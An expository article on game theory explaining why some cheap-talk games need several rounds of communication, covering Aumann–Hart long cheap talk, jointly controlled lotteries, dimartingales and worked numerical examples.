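# How many rounds of cheap talk a game needs: lower bounds and unbounded conversations, from Forges and Aumann–Hart onward

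## What does it mean for a game to need a number of rounds of cheap talk?

Cheap talk is communication that commits nobody to anything and affects payoffs only through the decisions people make after hearing it. One example is a job candidate telling an employer which tasks would suit her. Much of the economics of cheap talk starts from a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which an expert with a known bias sends one message to a decision-maker. The study of conversations with several rounds grew out of older work. In the late 1960s, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns wrote reports for the US Disarmament Agency on long-run dealings between a party with private information and a party without it. They found equilibria in which the informed party has to reveal what it knows in two stages, with a joint coin flip in between (Forges 2019, *Games with incomplete information*).

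In *Long Cheap Talk*, Aumann and Hart (2003) extended the idea to plain conversation before a single decision. They showed that long conversations can achieve more than a single message even when only one side has anything to reveal. This seems puzzling, because the informed side could put everything it knows into one message. The explanation involves incentives and requires some definitions.

### The game and its talking phase

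The game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows the state of the world, called the sender's type. The receiver does not know it, and takes the only action that affects payoffs. There are finitely many types $k$ and actions $a$. Chance draws type $k$ with probability $p^k$, and both players know the prior $p$. When the type is $k$ and the receiver takes action $a$, the sender gets $U^k(a)$ and the receiver gets $V^k(a)$.

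If nobody talks, the receiver takes whichever action maximises $\sum_k p^k V^k(a)$, and may randomise when several tie. This is a silent equilibrium at the belief $p$. It gives the sender an interim payoff, a list of expected payoffs, one for each type.

The $n$-round game, which Forges writes $CT_n(p)$, has $n$ exchanges of messages between the draw of the type and the action. In each exchange, both players send a message simultaneously, and both then see the pair. The sender's message can depend on the type and all earlier messages, while the receiver's can depend only on the earlier messages. After the last exchange, the receiver acts. An equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game, in which neither the receiver nor any type of sender can gain by changing strategy alone. $E_n(p)$ denotes the set of equilibrium payoffs, each consisting of the sender's interim payoff and the receiver's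 expected payoff.

With $n=1$ this is the ordinary sender-receiver game. The receiver's message adds nothing there, since the receiver can randomise when choosing the action.

### Splitting a belief

A small example from Forges's lecture slides, *Fifty six years of cheap talk*, shows what a message can do and what can prevent it from working. A job candidate is either creative or administrative, with equal probability. An employer must give the candidate one of four tasks. In each cell below, the candidate's payoff comes first and the employer's second.

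| | Administration, local | Administration, exotic | Creation, exotic | Creation, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative type | 7, 0 | 1, 3 | 6, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Administrative type | 3, 5 | 5, 4 | 0, 3 | 9, 0 |

The employer wants a task that fits the candidate's type. As the probability that the candidate is creative rises from 0 to 1, the employer's best choice shifts from left to right in the table, changing at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. At the prior of 1/2, the employer is indifferent between the two exotic tasks. Without any talk, the employer then gets 3.5 and the candidate gets 3 on average over the two types.

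Complete honesty is not an equilibrium. A creative candidate who tells the truth gets the local creative task, worth 3 to her, but she would get 7 by claiming to be administrative. An administrative candidate who tells the truth also gets 3, but would get 9 by lying.

Suppose the candidate is partially honest and sends one of two messages, L or R. A creative candidate sends L with probability 1/4 and R with probability 3/4, and an administrative candidate does the reverse. By Bayes' rule, an employer who hears L puts probability 1/4 on the creative type, and one who hears R puts probability 3/4 on it. Each message occurs half the time, so the two posteriors average to the prior of 1/2.

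That averaging is the only restriction Bayes' rule imposes. Take any finite collection of posteriors $p_m$, with weights $\pi(m)$ that average them to the prior, and let type $k$ send message $m$ with probability

$$\sigma^k(m) = \frac{\pi(m)\,p_m^k}{p^k}.$$

For each type these probabilities sum to one, because the posteriors average to $p$. The total probability of message $m$ is $\sum_k p^k\sigma^k(m) = \pi(m)$. The receiver's posterior on type $k$ after hearing $m$ is therefore $p^k\sigma^k(m)/\pi(m) = p_m^k$, as intended. Game theorists call this the splitting lemma. It implies that one message can produce any distribution of the receiver's beliefs that a longer conversation can.

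### Why the sender has to be indifferent

Bayes' rule does not guarantee that the candidate is willing to randomise as just described. Suppose the employer answers L with the exotic administrative task and R with the exotic creative task, both of which are optimal at the new beliefs. A creative candidate then gets 1 from L and 6 from R, so she always sends R. An administrative candidate gets 5 from L and 0 from R, so he always sends L. The messages now reveal the type, so the employer switches to the local tasks, and each type then wants to imitate the other.

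The way out is to use the employer's ties. At a belief of exactly 1/4 the two administrative tasks are equally good for the employer, and at 3/4 the two creative tasks are. Let the employer answer L with the local administrative task with probability $x$ (otherwise the exotic one), and answer R with the exotic creative task with probability $y$ (otherwise the local one). The creative type is indifferent between L and R when

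$$1 + 6x = 3 + 3y,$$

and the administrative type when

$$5 - 2x = 9 - 9y.$$

The only solution is $x = 5/8$ and $y = 7/12$. A creative candidate then expects 4.75 from either message, an administrative candidate expects 3.75 from either, and the employer gets 3.75. These numbers all depend on the employer mixing in exactly the right proportions.

In general, if a type sends two messages with positive probability, both must give it the same expected payoff, and no message it avoids can give it more. In a longer conversation, the payoff to a message is the expected payoff from everything that follows, including later messages. When every type uses every message, the equal-payoff condition gives each type one fewer equation than there are messages. The example had two equations and two free numbers, but in other games the receiver's ties may leave too few free numbers to solve all the equations.

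Even when the sender can be kept indifferent between messages, doing so can lower the sender's payoff. Forges gives an example, due to Andrés Salamanca, that in effect keeps the employer's payoffs above but gives every type of candidate payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1 from the four tasks in order. Let the prior probability of the creative type be 2/5. One message can split this belief into 1/2, with probability 4/5, and 0, with probability 1/5. At belief 0 the employer assigns the local administrative task, worth 2 to the candidate. At belief 1/2 the exotic creative task, worth 3, is among the employer's best choices, but if the employer always chose it, no candidate would send the other message. The employer therefore has to mix it with the exotic administrative task until the candidate's payoff falls to 2. If the candidate could have committed beforehand to a test producing the same two beliefs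 (the setting known as Bayesian persuasion), the employer could have chosen the exotic creative task whenever the belief was 1/2, and the candidate would have averaged 2.8. The beliefs are the same in both cases, so the difference in payoff comes entirely from the need to keep the candidate indifferent.

### A coin that neither player can load

The receiver knows nothing that the sender does not, but still sends messages so that the two players can flip a coin together.

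Each player privately tosses a fair coin, and both announce the result at the same moment. If the announcements match, the conversation goes one way; if they differ, it goes the other. Suppose the receiver cheats and announces heads with some probability $q$ of its own choosing. The sender's coin is still fair, so the probability of a match is

$$q\cdot\tfrac12 + (1-q)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac12,$$

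whatever $q$ is. The same calculation applies to a cheating sender, of either type. This procedure is a jointly controlled lottery.

The players may well care how the toss comes out. Suppose the candidate and the employer agree to hold the L-or-R exchange described above after a match, and that after a mismatch the candidate will say nothing informative and the employer will assign the exotic administrative task. A creative candidate prefers a match, which is worth 4.75 to her, to a mismatch, which is worth 1. An administrative candidate prefers a mismatch, which is worth 5 to her, to a match, which is worth 3.75. The employer prefers a match, by 3.75 to 3.5. None of them can shift the odds, so none has a reason to depart from the fair coin. Before the toss, a creative candidate expects 2.875 and an administrative candidate expects 4.375.

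The players must make their announcements simultaneously, because a player who heard the other's announcement first could choose the outcome. The method therefore cannot be used when only one player can send a message in each period, which *Cheap-Talk with Random Stopping* (Amitai, 1996) calls *polite talk*.

Rational odds other than one half need only a larger set of possible messages. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to $N-1$, and they divide the sum by $N$ and take the remainder. Every remainder has probability $1/N$ as long as one player picks uniformly at random. Forges and Koessler (2006) note in *Long Persuasion Games* that irrational odds can require infinitely many lotteries. Some models avoid this difficulty by treating the lottery as a public random draw from the interval between 0 and 1.

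This kind of lottery changes the sender's expected payoffs but not the receiver's belief, because the coins are independent of the sender's type. An informative message changes the receiver's belief, while the indifference condition keeps each type's expected payoff the same. Long conversations alternate between these two steps, and a dimartingale is the mathematical object that records the alternation.

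### What a lower bound claims

Players can always ignore an extra round, so any payoff they can reach in $n$ rounds they can also reach in $n+1$. The equilibrium sets are therefore nested:

$$E_1(p) \subseteq E_2(p) \subseteq E_3(p) \subseteq \cdots$$

Forges and Koessler note this for a variant of the game in which the sender can also prove claims, and the same reasoning applies to pure cheap talk. A lower bound of $n$ rounds means that some equilibrium payoff of a longer conversation lies outside $E_{n-1}(p)$. The founding example of such a bound in economics is Forges (1990), *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, which constructs equilibrium payoffs "requiring at least two signaling steps" and others that require a conversation with no deadline.

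Proving that $n$ rounds are necessary for a payoff is harder than proving that they are enough. A single equilibrium with that payoff shows that $n$ rounds are enough, but showing that $n-1$ rounds are not requires ruling out every pair of strategies with every possible set of messages. This is why researchers came to rely on geometry.

The claim concerns the number of rounds, not the capacity of a message, because no enlargement of the vocabulary can achieve a payoff outside $E_1(p)$. In a one-round game, a message affects payoffs only through the action, possibly randomised, that the receiver takes in response. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, uses this to show that a vocabulary with one word for each randomised action is always rich enough. Relabelling every message with the response it produces in equilibrium does not worsen any player's incentives. Often a much smaller vocabulary is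 enough, such as one word per type.

Restricting the vocabulary can create a need for more rounds. Amitai has a game with three types in which the sender can reveal everything in one step with three messages, but needs two steps with only two messages. Counts of rounds mean little unless message sets are large enough to remove this effect, and the lower bounds that matter here allow the players as many messages per round as they like. When rounds are unlimited, two messages per period are enough to generate the full set of equilibria if only one side has private information, a result of Aumann and Hart that Amitai (1996) reports in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*.

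A game that needs three rounds of cheap talk still has equilibria that need none. If the sender's messages are unrelated to the type, the receiver does best to ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender gains nothing by making them informative. This "babbling" equilibrium exists at every prior. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, add that babbling can follow any history of messages, so a conversation in equilibrium can become uninformative at any point. A lower bound on the number of rounds shows that a shorter deadline would rule out some equilibrium outcomes, but not which of the remaining equilibria the players would choose.

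### How to count

Papers define a round differently, so their round counts are easy to misread. The standard test case is a conversation that Vijay Krishna and John Morgan described in 2004. The sender makes a report, the two players hold a jointly controlled lottery, and depending on the result, the sender may make a second report. Chen and colleagues count two rounds, because in their model a round is a message from the sender followed by a lottery. Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, count three stages because they treat the lottery as a separate stage.

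Both counts are correct. The first report and the lottery can take place in one simultaneous exchange, in which the sender announces the report and a random number while the receiver announces another random number. This works even when the lottery's odds depend on the report, since the report can determine how the players interpret the sum of the two numbers. The second report must come later, because sending it in the same exchange would reveal it whatever the lottery's outcome.

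From here on, a round is one exchange in which both players may send a message simultaneously, so Krishna and Morgan's conversation takes two rounds. A conversation with $s$ informative reports and a lottery between each report and the next takes $s$ rounds, or $2s-1$ stages if we count each lottery as a separate stage. A lottery before the first report adds one round, or one stage.

### Deadlines, and talk without them

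Talk is bounded when the players know before they start that it will end by some fixed round $n$, however large. The payoffs available through bounded talk are those in $E_n(p)$ for at least one $n$.

Talk is unbounded when it is certain to end but has no deadline fixed in advance. Suppose the players toss their joint coin in every round and stop at the first match. They stop with probability one, after two rounds on average, but for every $n$ they are still talking after round $n$ with probability $1/2^n$. Vida and Forges model open-ended talk by having both players say "continue" or "stop" at the beginning of each stage, and the conversation ends as soon as either says "stop". For some games, even a very distant deadline makes a difference. Forges describes an equilibrium payoff that players cannot reach in $CT_n(p)$ for any $n$, but can reach in a conversation that always ends but has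 no preset deadline.

Everlasting talk may never end. To define payoffs in that case, theorists let the players choose their actions "at infinity", after an endless sequence of messages. Amitai considers this a weakness of the model as a description of real life. The general characterisation of equilibrium payoffs does not exclude equilibria that depend on everlasting talk, but in 2019 Forges knew of no game that has one.

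## Why can a second round of messages achieve what one cannot?

In a one-round game, the sender knows how the receiver will respond to each message and picks the best one. In a longer conversation, the sender may have to speak while part of what follows is undecided, which can make some statements credible that otherwise would not be. Aumann and Hart discuss a small example in which the players signal first and then compromise.

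Unlike in the earlier games, both players act in this one. After the talk, the sender picks a row and the receiver simultaneously picks a column. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

| State 1 | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 6, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 2, 6 | 3, 0 |

| State 2 | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

In state 2 both players want column R. In state 1 they want to coordinate, but the sender prefers T with L and the receiver prefers B with C. Suppose the sender reports the state, and after a report of state 1 the players toss a joint coin to choose between those two cells. A type 1 sender then expects $(6+2)/2 = 4$, a type 2 sender gets 4, and the receiver expects 4 in either state. Neither type wants to lie. If type 1 claimed to be type 2, the receiver would play R and type 1 would get 3. If type 2 claimed to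 be type 1, the receiver would play L or C and type 2 would get 0.

The sender's report is credible only if the sender makes it before knowing how the coin will land. Suppose the players toss the coin first. If it picks B and C, type 1 gets 2 by reporting honestly and 3 by claiming to be type 2, so it lies and the plan fails. When the report comes first, type 1 dislikes that coin result just as much, but by the time the coin lands the receiver already knows the state and will not play R.

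The sender cannot produce these payoffs if it is the only one talking, however many messages it sends. Type 2 gets 4 only if the receiver always plays R. Type 1 would get 3 from any message that leads to R, so it must use messages that type 2 never sends. Those messages reveal state 1, and the two players then play an equilibrium of the first table. That table has three equilibria, worth 6, 2 and 3/2 to the sender. Type 1 would always pick the message leading to the best one available, so it would get one of those three payoffs and not 4.

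So the order of the steps matters here, and so does the receiver's part in the coin toss. But one round is enough for this example, so it does not show that any game needs two. The sender can announce the state and one side of a coin at the same time as the receiver announces a side, and the players use the coins only if the report was "state 1". The sender still speaks before knowing the result of the toss. A conversation needs a second round only if the sender must hold something back until after the toss.

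### Signalling twice in a repeated game

Aumann, Maschler and Stearns described equilibria of this kind in a 1968 report on repeated games. Two players play the same game infinitely many times. Only the sender knows which of several payoff tables applies, and both players care only about their long-run average payoffs. A finite number of early moves doesn't affect those averages, so the sender can use its first moves as coded messages.

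In *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, Hart (1982) calls the simplest informative equilibria of these games "enforceable joint plans". The sender signals once, and then both players follow a pattern of play that reveals nothing more. Each type of sender must be indifferent between the signals it uses, just as in a one-round conversation. The players can also use a jointly controlled lottery to choose between several joint plans, and so reach any average of the joint-plan payoffs. The equilibria with two signals and a lottery in between give payoffs outside this larger set, as Forges recounts in her 2019 survey.

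It was not clear that ordinary conversation would have the same property. In the 1968 model, the sender's moves affect payoffs as well as carrying information. Players also keep to their agreements because anyone who deviates faces punishment for the rest of the game. For some priors, the model does not even have an equilibrium in which the sender reveals nothing.

Forges removed these complications in *Note on Nash equilibria in infinitely repeated games with incomplete information* (1984), where the sender does nothing but transmit information. The receiver's action alone then determines the payoffs. A receiver who wanted to punish the sender at belief $p$ could hold the sender's average payoff down to

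$$\min_a \sum_k p^k U^k(a).$$

This is a minimum of linear functions of $p$ and therefore concave, so revealing information could only lower the sender's average further. Every action the receiver might take gives the sender at least this much, so threats of punishment add nothing. There is also a silent equilibrium at every belief, unlike in the 1968 model.

Forges's first example has equilibria that need two signalling stages. She points out that games of this kind translate directly into cheap talk before a single decision. Joint plans give the same payoffs as one-round conversations. A signal, followed by a lottery and a second signal, gives the payoffs of a conversation that she counts as three stages and this report counts as two rounds. In the example, every type of sender does better in the longer conversation than in any equilibrium of the one-round game. Her other example has no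 upper limit on the number of signalling stages. Her original purpose was to show how ordinary equilibria of these games differ from correlated equilibria, in which the players observe related private signals before the game starts. In *Non-Zero Sum Repeated Games and Information Transmission* (1994), she credits the 1968 analysis with "fundamental hints" for solving one-shot games of information transmission.

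### A game that needs two rounds

The following game has the same property as Forges's game, and a reader can check all of it by hand. The sender is type 1 with probability 20% and type 2 otherwise. The receiver must forecast the probability that the sender is type 1, choosing from 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. The receiver starts with 25 points and loses the square of the error, measured in steps of 20 percentage points. The sender's payoffs depend on the forecast in a less regular way. As before, the sender's payoff comes first.

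| Forecast | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4, 0 | 0, 9 | 2, 16 | 0, 21 | 8, 24 | 2, 25 |
| Type 2 | 3, 25 | 0, 24 | 6, 21 | 0, 16 | 0, 9 | 4, 0 |

With this scoring rule, the receiver's best forecast is the one closest to its belief. The receiver is indifferent between two forecasts only when its belief is halfway between them, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Without talk, the receiver forecasts 20% and both types of sender get 0.

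Full honesty is not an equilibrium, because type 2 gets 3 by telling the truth and 4 by claiming to be type 1. The following two-round conversation is an equilibrium.

In the first round, the sender says "low" or "high", and the two players toss a joint coin in the same exchange. Type 1 always says "high". Type 2 says "low" with probability 15/16 and "high" with probability 1/16. "Low" therefore reveals type 2, and the receiver forecasts 0%. After "high", the receiver's belief in type 1 is

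$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\cdot\frac{1}{16}} = 0.8.$$

If the sender said "high" and the coins match, the informative talk is over and the receiver forecasts 80%. If they differ, the sender makes a second report in the second round, saying "maybe" or "surely". Type 2 always says "maybe". Type 1 says "maybe" with probability 1/6 and "surely" with probability 5/6. "Surely" reveals type 1, so the receiver forecasts 100%. "Maybe" lowers the belief from 80% to 40%, because

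$$\frac{0.8\cdot\frac16}{0.8\cdot\frac16 + 0.2} = 0.4,$$

and the receiver forecasts 40%.

We can check the sender's incentives by starting from the end. In the second report, type 1 gets 2 from either word and is willing to randomise. Type 2 gets 6 from "maybe" and would get 4 from "surely", so it says "maybe". In the first round, type 1 expects

$$\tfrac12\cdot 8 + \tfrac12\cdot 2 = 5$$

from "high" and would get 4 from "low", so it says "high". Type 2 expects

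$$\tfrac12\cdot 0 + \tfrac12\cdot 6 = 3$$

from "high" and gets 3 from "low", so it is willing to randomise too. The receiver always gives the forecast closest to its belief. No one can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, worth 5 to type 1 and 3 to type 2.

### Why one round falls short

To show that one round cannot do as well, we have to consider every one-round equilibrium. We start with the message that leaves the receiver with the lowest belief in type 1. The receiver's possible beliefs average to the prior of 20%, so the lowest is at most 20%.

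If the lowest belief is above 10%, the receiver forecasts 20%. Both types sometimes send the message, because it rules out neither, so both have an equilibrium payoff of 0. If the lowest belief is exactly 10%, the receiver may mix forecasts of 0% and 20%, and type 1 gets some fraction of 4 while type 2 gets the same fraction of 3. If the lowest belief is below 10%, the receiver forecasts 0%. Type 2 then gets exactly 3, and type 1 gets at least 4, because it could always send this message.

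Type 2 therefore never gets more than 3, and it can get 3 only in an equilibrium that gives type 1 at least 4. No such equilibrium exists. Some other message would have to raise the belief above 20%, and type 1, which sends that message, would have to get at least 4 from it. Among the forecasts the receiver might then give, only 80% is worth more than 2 to type 1. The receiver uses that forecast only at beliefs from 70% to 90%. At those beliefs type 2 also sends the message sometimes, and so must get exactly 3 from it. Forecasts of 60% and 80% give type 2 nothing. The receiver would have to be at a belief of 90% and forecast 100% with probability 3/4, which gives type 2 the required 3. But type 1 would then get

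$$\tfrac34\cdot 2 + \tfrac14\cdot 8 = 3.5,$$

which is less than 4.

So every one-round equilibrium gives type 1 less than 4 and type 2 less than 3. The best of them splits the receiver's belief into 10% and 90%, and the receiver mixes at both. It gives 64/17 to type 1 and 48/17 to type 2. The second round makes all three parties better off:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talk | 0 | 0 | 21 |
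| Best one-round equilibrium | 3.76 | 2.82 | 22.5 |
| Two-round equilibrium above | 5 | 3 | 24.25 |

The sender must signal twice to get 5 as type 1 and 3 as type 2. Tossing a coin before a single report would not be enough, because the players would then be choosing at random among one-round equilibria. Each of these gives type 1 less than 5 and type 2 less than 3, so their average does too.

### What the lottery does

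Type 1 wants a forecast of 80%, and the receiver gives that forecast only if some type 2 senders also say "high". It is difficult to make type 2 willing to say "high" sometimes but not always.

Suppose there were no second report and the receiver always forecast 80% after "high". Type 2 would get 0 from "high" and 3 from "low", so it would always say "low". The receiver would then know that "high" came from type 1 and would forecast 100%. But then type 2 would rather say "high" and get 4.

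Suppose instead that the second report always followed. Type 2 would expect 6 from "high", so it would never say "low". The first message would carry no information, and the receiver's belief would still be 20% before the second report. After that report, 40% and 100% could not be the only possible beliefs, because the possible beliefs have to average to 20%.

The coin puts type 2 between these two cases. If the second report follows with probability $\lambda$, type 2 expects $6\lambda$ from "high". At $\lambda = 1/2$, this equals the 3 it gets from "low". The required $\lambda$ depends on the payoffs. If the 0% forecast were worth 2 to type 2, for instance, $\lambda$ would have to be $1/3$.

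The receiver cannot produce the same effect by mixing forecasts after "high", because at a belief of 80% it has only one best forecast. It will forecast 40%, the outcome type 2 is hoping for, only if type 1 sometimes reveals itself first by saying "surely". The lottery therefore has to be over whether the sender discloses more, and neither player can be trusted to make that choice alone. After "high", the receiver would always ask for a second report, since it expects 23 points with one and 21 without, while type 1 would always refuse, since it gets 2 with one and 8 without.

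The sender also has to hold back the second report until the players have seen the coins. If the sender gave both reports in the first exchange, the receiver would know the second one even when the coins matched. Its belief would then be 40% or 100%, so it would no longer forecast 80%. In Aumann and Hart's example, the sender has nothing left to disclose after the toss, so one exchange is enough.

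When the coins match, a type 2 sender who said "high" is about to get nothing and would still like to make the second report. The equilibrium survives because any talk at that point is babbling, which the receiver ignores. Type 2 also wishes it had said "low", just as type 1 in Aumann and Hart's example regrets its honesty when the coin picks B and C. In both games the sender would send a different message if it knew the result of the coin toss first.

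## Which outcomes can a conversation of any length reach?

In each step of the two-round conversation in the forecasting game, either the sender says something informative or the two players toss a joint coin. Longer conversations need no other kinds of step. Hart proved this for repeated games, and Aumann and Hart proved it for talk before a single decision. Their theorems turn the question of which payoffs players can reach by talking into a geometric one.

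### Following a conversation from outside

At every point in the conversation, an observer who knows the equilibrium strategies and hears everything said can work out the receiver's belief $p$, the sender's interim payoff $u = (u^1, u^2, \dots)$ from then on, and the receiver's expected payoff $v$. The table below gives these values at each step of the two-round equilibrium of the forecasting game. It splits the first exchange in two, as if the observer heard the sender's word just before seeing the coins.

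| Point in the conversation | Chance of getting there | Belief in type 1 | Sender's payoffs (type 1, type 2) | Receiver's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20% | 5, 3 | 24.25 |
| "Low" | 3/4 | 0% | 5, 3 | 25 |
| "High" | 1/4 | 80% | 5, 3 | 22 |
| "High", coins match | 1/8 | 80% | 8, 0 | 21 |
| "High", coins differ | 1/8 | 80% | 2, 6 | 23 |
| "High", coins differ, "maybe" | 1/24 | 40% | 2, 6 | 19 |
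| "High", coins differ, "surely" | 1/12 | 100% | 2, 6 | 25 |

Wherever the conversation branches, the branches average to the row they came from. A message from the sender changes the belief but not the sender's payoffs, and a coin toss changes those payoffs but not the belief.

This holds in every equilibrium, because the sender is indifferent between the messages it uses and the coins are independent of its type. The receiver's payoff $v$ can change in either kind of step. No indifference condition applies to $v$, because the receiver does not choose the sender's messages and cannot shift the odds of a lottery.

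### Types that the receiver has ruled out

Two of the sender's payoffs in the table are fictitious. After "low" the receiver forecasts 0%, which would give type 1 a payoff of 4, but the table lists 5. After "surely" the receiver forecasts 100%, which would give type 2 a payoff of 4, but the table lists 6.

In both cases the receiver has ruled the type out, because that type never sends the message. Type 1 avoids "low" because it expects 5 from "high" and would get only 4 from "low". Its payoffs satisfy an inequality, whereas a type that uses both messages must expect the same payoff from each. Hart lets the observer raise the payoff of a ruled-out type to any higher number within the range of payoffs in the game. The inequality then becomes an equality, and the sender's whole list of payoffs stays fixed. The observer may not lower a payoff, because if type 1 could really get more than 5 from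 "low", it would say "low" and the equilibrium would fail.

With this convention we can describe where a conversation may end. Let $S$ be the set of triples $(p,u,v)$ for which the receiver has an optimal action $\alpha$ at belief $p$, possibly randomised, such that

$$v = \sum_k p^k V^k(\alpha), \qquad u^k = U^k(\alpha) \text{ if } p^k > 0, \qquad u^k \ge U^k(\alpha) \text{ if } p^k = 0.$$

These are the equilibria of the game without talk, except that a type with probability zero may be assigned a higher payoff than it would actually get. Every type has positive probability at the prior, so the starting payoffs are always ones the types actually get.

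In Aumann and Hart's more general model, the sender may also take an action after the talk. $S$ then contains the equilibria of the game in which both players act at belief $p$. The payoff listed for a ruled-out type must be at least what that type could get from its best action against the receiver's action.

### The dimartingale and the two theorems

A martingale is a sequence of random quantities whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. A dimartingale is a martingale of triples $(p_n, u_n, v_n)$ in which, at every step,

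$$p_{n+1} = p_n \quad\text{or}\quad u_{n+1} = u_n.$$

Which of the two stays fixed may depend on what has happened so far. All the quantities are bounded, so by a standard theorem of probability the sequence converges with probability one.

Aumann and Hart's theorem covers every two-person game in which one player is better informed and the two can talk without a deadline before they act. A pair $(u,v)$ is an equilibrium payoff at prior $p$ if and only if some dimartingale starts at $(p,u,v)$ and its limit is in $S$ with probability one.

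Hart's 1985 theorem has the same form but concerns infinitely repeated games. The permitted endpoints are different because players in a repeated game can agree on a pattern of play and punish anyone who departs from it. An endpoint consists of a belief and the average payoffs from some fixed mix of action pairs, and each player must receive at least a minimum payoff.

The sender's minimum applies to all types at once. Let $w(q)$ be the most that the sender can guarantee in one play of the game if its payoff table is the average of the types' tables with weights $q$. The condition is

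$$\sum_k q^k u^k \ge w(q) \quad\text{for every } q.$$

By a 1956 theorem of David Blackwell, the receiver can hold every type to its listed payoff without knowing which type it faces exactly when this condition holds. The receiver's minimum at belief $p$ is the value at $p$ of the largest convex function lying below the receiver's one-shot guarantee. The function has to be convex because a sender who is punishing the receiver can also choose how much to reveal.

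Both theorems depend on the condition that only one of $p$ and $u$ may change at a time. Hart notes that without it the reachable set would be the set of all averages of endpoints. In the forecasting game, the receiver can forecast 0% at a belief of 0%, which is worth 3 to type 2, or 40% at a belief of 40%, which is worth 6. The average of these two endpoints has a belief of 20% and a payoff of 4.5 for type 2. But no step of a conversation can lead to both endpoints, because the belief and type 2's payoff would have to change together.

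The same condition makes the sender's expected payoff averaged over types, $\sum_k p^k u^k$, a martingale, because only one of $p$ and $u$ changes at a time. The product of two martingales is not usually a martingale. In the table, the average starts at 3.4. It becomes 3 after "low" and 4.6 after "high", and $\tfrac34\cdot 3 + \tfrac14\cdot 4.6 = 3.4$.

### From an equilibrium to a dimartingale

One direction of each theorem starts with an arbitrary equilibrium and derives a dimartingale from it. The players may use any messages and may mix information and coin tosses in the same exchange. Hart handles this by splitting every exchange into two half-steps, adding the sender's message first and then the receiver's.

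The sender's message can change the belief $p$, but every type that uses the message keeps the same expected payoff because it is indifferent among the messages it uses. The receiver's message can change the sender's expected payoffs $u$ but not the belief, because the receiver doesn't know the type. So each half-step keeps either $u$ or $p$ fixed.

To handle messages that a type avoids, Hart starts with the most that type $k$ could still get by playing optimally after each history. This maximum falls whenever the sender's message is not one of the best for type $k$, and Hart adds back all the drops so far. After "low", type 1 could get at most 4, down from 5, so Hart adds back 1 and the total for type 1 is still 5.

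The last step is to show that the account equals the real payoff of every type the receiver still considers possible, which is the definition of an endpoint. By construction, the account is never below the type's real payoff. The martingale property of $\sum_k p^k u^k$ implies that the accounts, averaged over types and outcomes, equal the sender's real average payoff. Since no account is too low and the average is correct, none can be too high, except for types with probability zero.

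When the conversation precedes a single decision, the rest is straightforward. The receiver acts after hearing everything and chooses an optimal action at its final belief, so the limit lies in $S$. Hart's repeated game is harder because the sender's moves carry information and affect payoffs throughout. He shows that after enough stages the sender has revealed almost everything it will ever reveal. From then on it behaves nearly the same way whatever its type, so play is close to a non-revealing equilibrium. Average payoffs might not converge, so Hart uses a generalised limit that assigns a value to every bounded sequence.

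### From a dimartingale to strategies

In the other direction, the players use a given dimartingale as a script. If the next step changes the belief, the sender chooses its message with the probabilities from the splitting lemma, and the players ignore the receiver's message. If the next step changes the sender's payoffs, the players hold a jointly controlled lottery with the right odds. At the end, the receiver plays the silent equilibrium the script has led to. The players treat any message outside the script as one of the scripted messages.

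Different types take each path through the script with different probabilities. In the forecasting game, the overall chance of "high" is 1/4, but for type 1 it is 1. Type 1 still expects the 5 listed for it, even though the martingale averages use the overall chances, because $u$ changes only in lotteries, and a lottery has the same odds for every type. A type can change its probability of reaching a signalling step, or the message it sends there, without changing its expected payoff.

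This also explains why the sender has no reason to deviate. A type that sends a message meant for other types ends up at a point where its listed payoff is unchanged. Its real payoff may be lower than the listed one, which may be fictitious for a type that has been ruled out, but it is never higher. The receiver cannot gain by deviating during the talk either, because its only role there is to take part in lotteries whose odds it cannot change, and its final action is optimal given its final belief.

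In the repeated game, the players also have to earn the promised payoffs while they communicate. Hart lets them communicate only at the factorial stages (1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on). In between, they play the actions that give the payoffs for the current point in the script. Each interval is so much longer than all the earlier ones together that the average payoffs approach the promised ones. Players who see an opponent leave the script switch to a punishment that holds the opponent's payoff to its minimum. Hart's strategies are also approximate equilibria of any sufficiently long finite repetition, so the result does not depend on endless play.

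### How averaging steps correspond to rounds

The theorems describe conversations without a deadline, but the same construction also shows what a fixed number of rounds can achieve. It works backwards from the endpoints.

Let $D_0 = S$. Let $D_1$ contain every average of points in $D_0$ that share the same $u$. Let $D_2$ contain every average of points in $D_1$ that share the same $p$, and continue to alternate. Each averaging step adds one stage to the start of the conversation. In the forecasting game, the endpoints for "maybe" and "surely" share the payoffs (2, 6), and their average is the point just after the coins differ, which lies in $D_1$. That point shares a belief of 80% with the endpoint where the coins match, and their average is the point after "high", which lies in $D_2$. The point after "high" shares the payoffs (5, 3) with the endpoint after "low", and their average is the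 start of the conversation, which lies in $D_3$. The three averaging steps correspond to a report, a lottery and another report.

A report and the lottery after it fit into one simultaneous exchange, so three stages take two rounds. In general, when only the receiver acts,

$$(u,v) \in E_n(p) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (p,u,v) \in D_{2n-1},$$

provided that the lotteries may have any odds. A payoff needs $n$ rounds, then, if it belongs to $D_{2n-1}$ but not to $D_{2n-3}$.

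A lottery after the last report would add nothing here, because at a given belief the receiver can produce any average of silent equilibria by randomising over its own actions. Such a lottery can matter when both players act. In Aumann and Hart's example of signalling and then compromising, the players toss a coin after the report to choose between two equilibria, and neither player could produce the same mixture alone. In such games, the backward construction has to begin with a lottery, and $n$ rounds correspond to $2n$ averaging steps.

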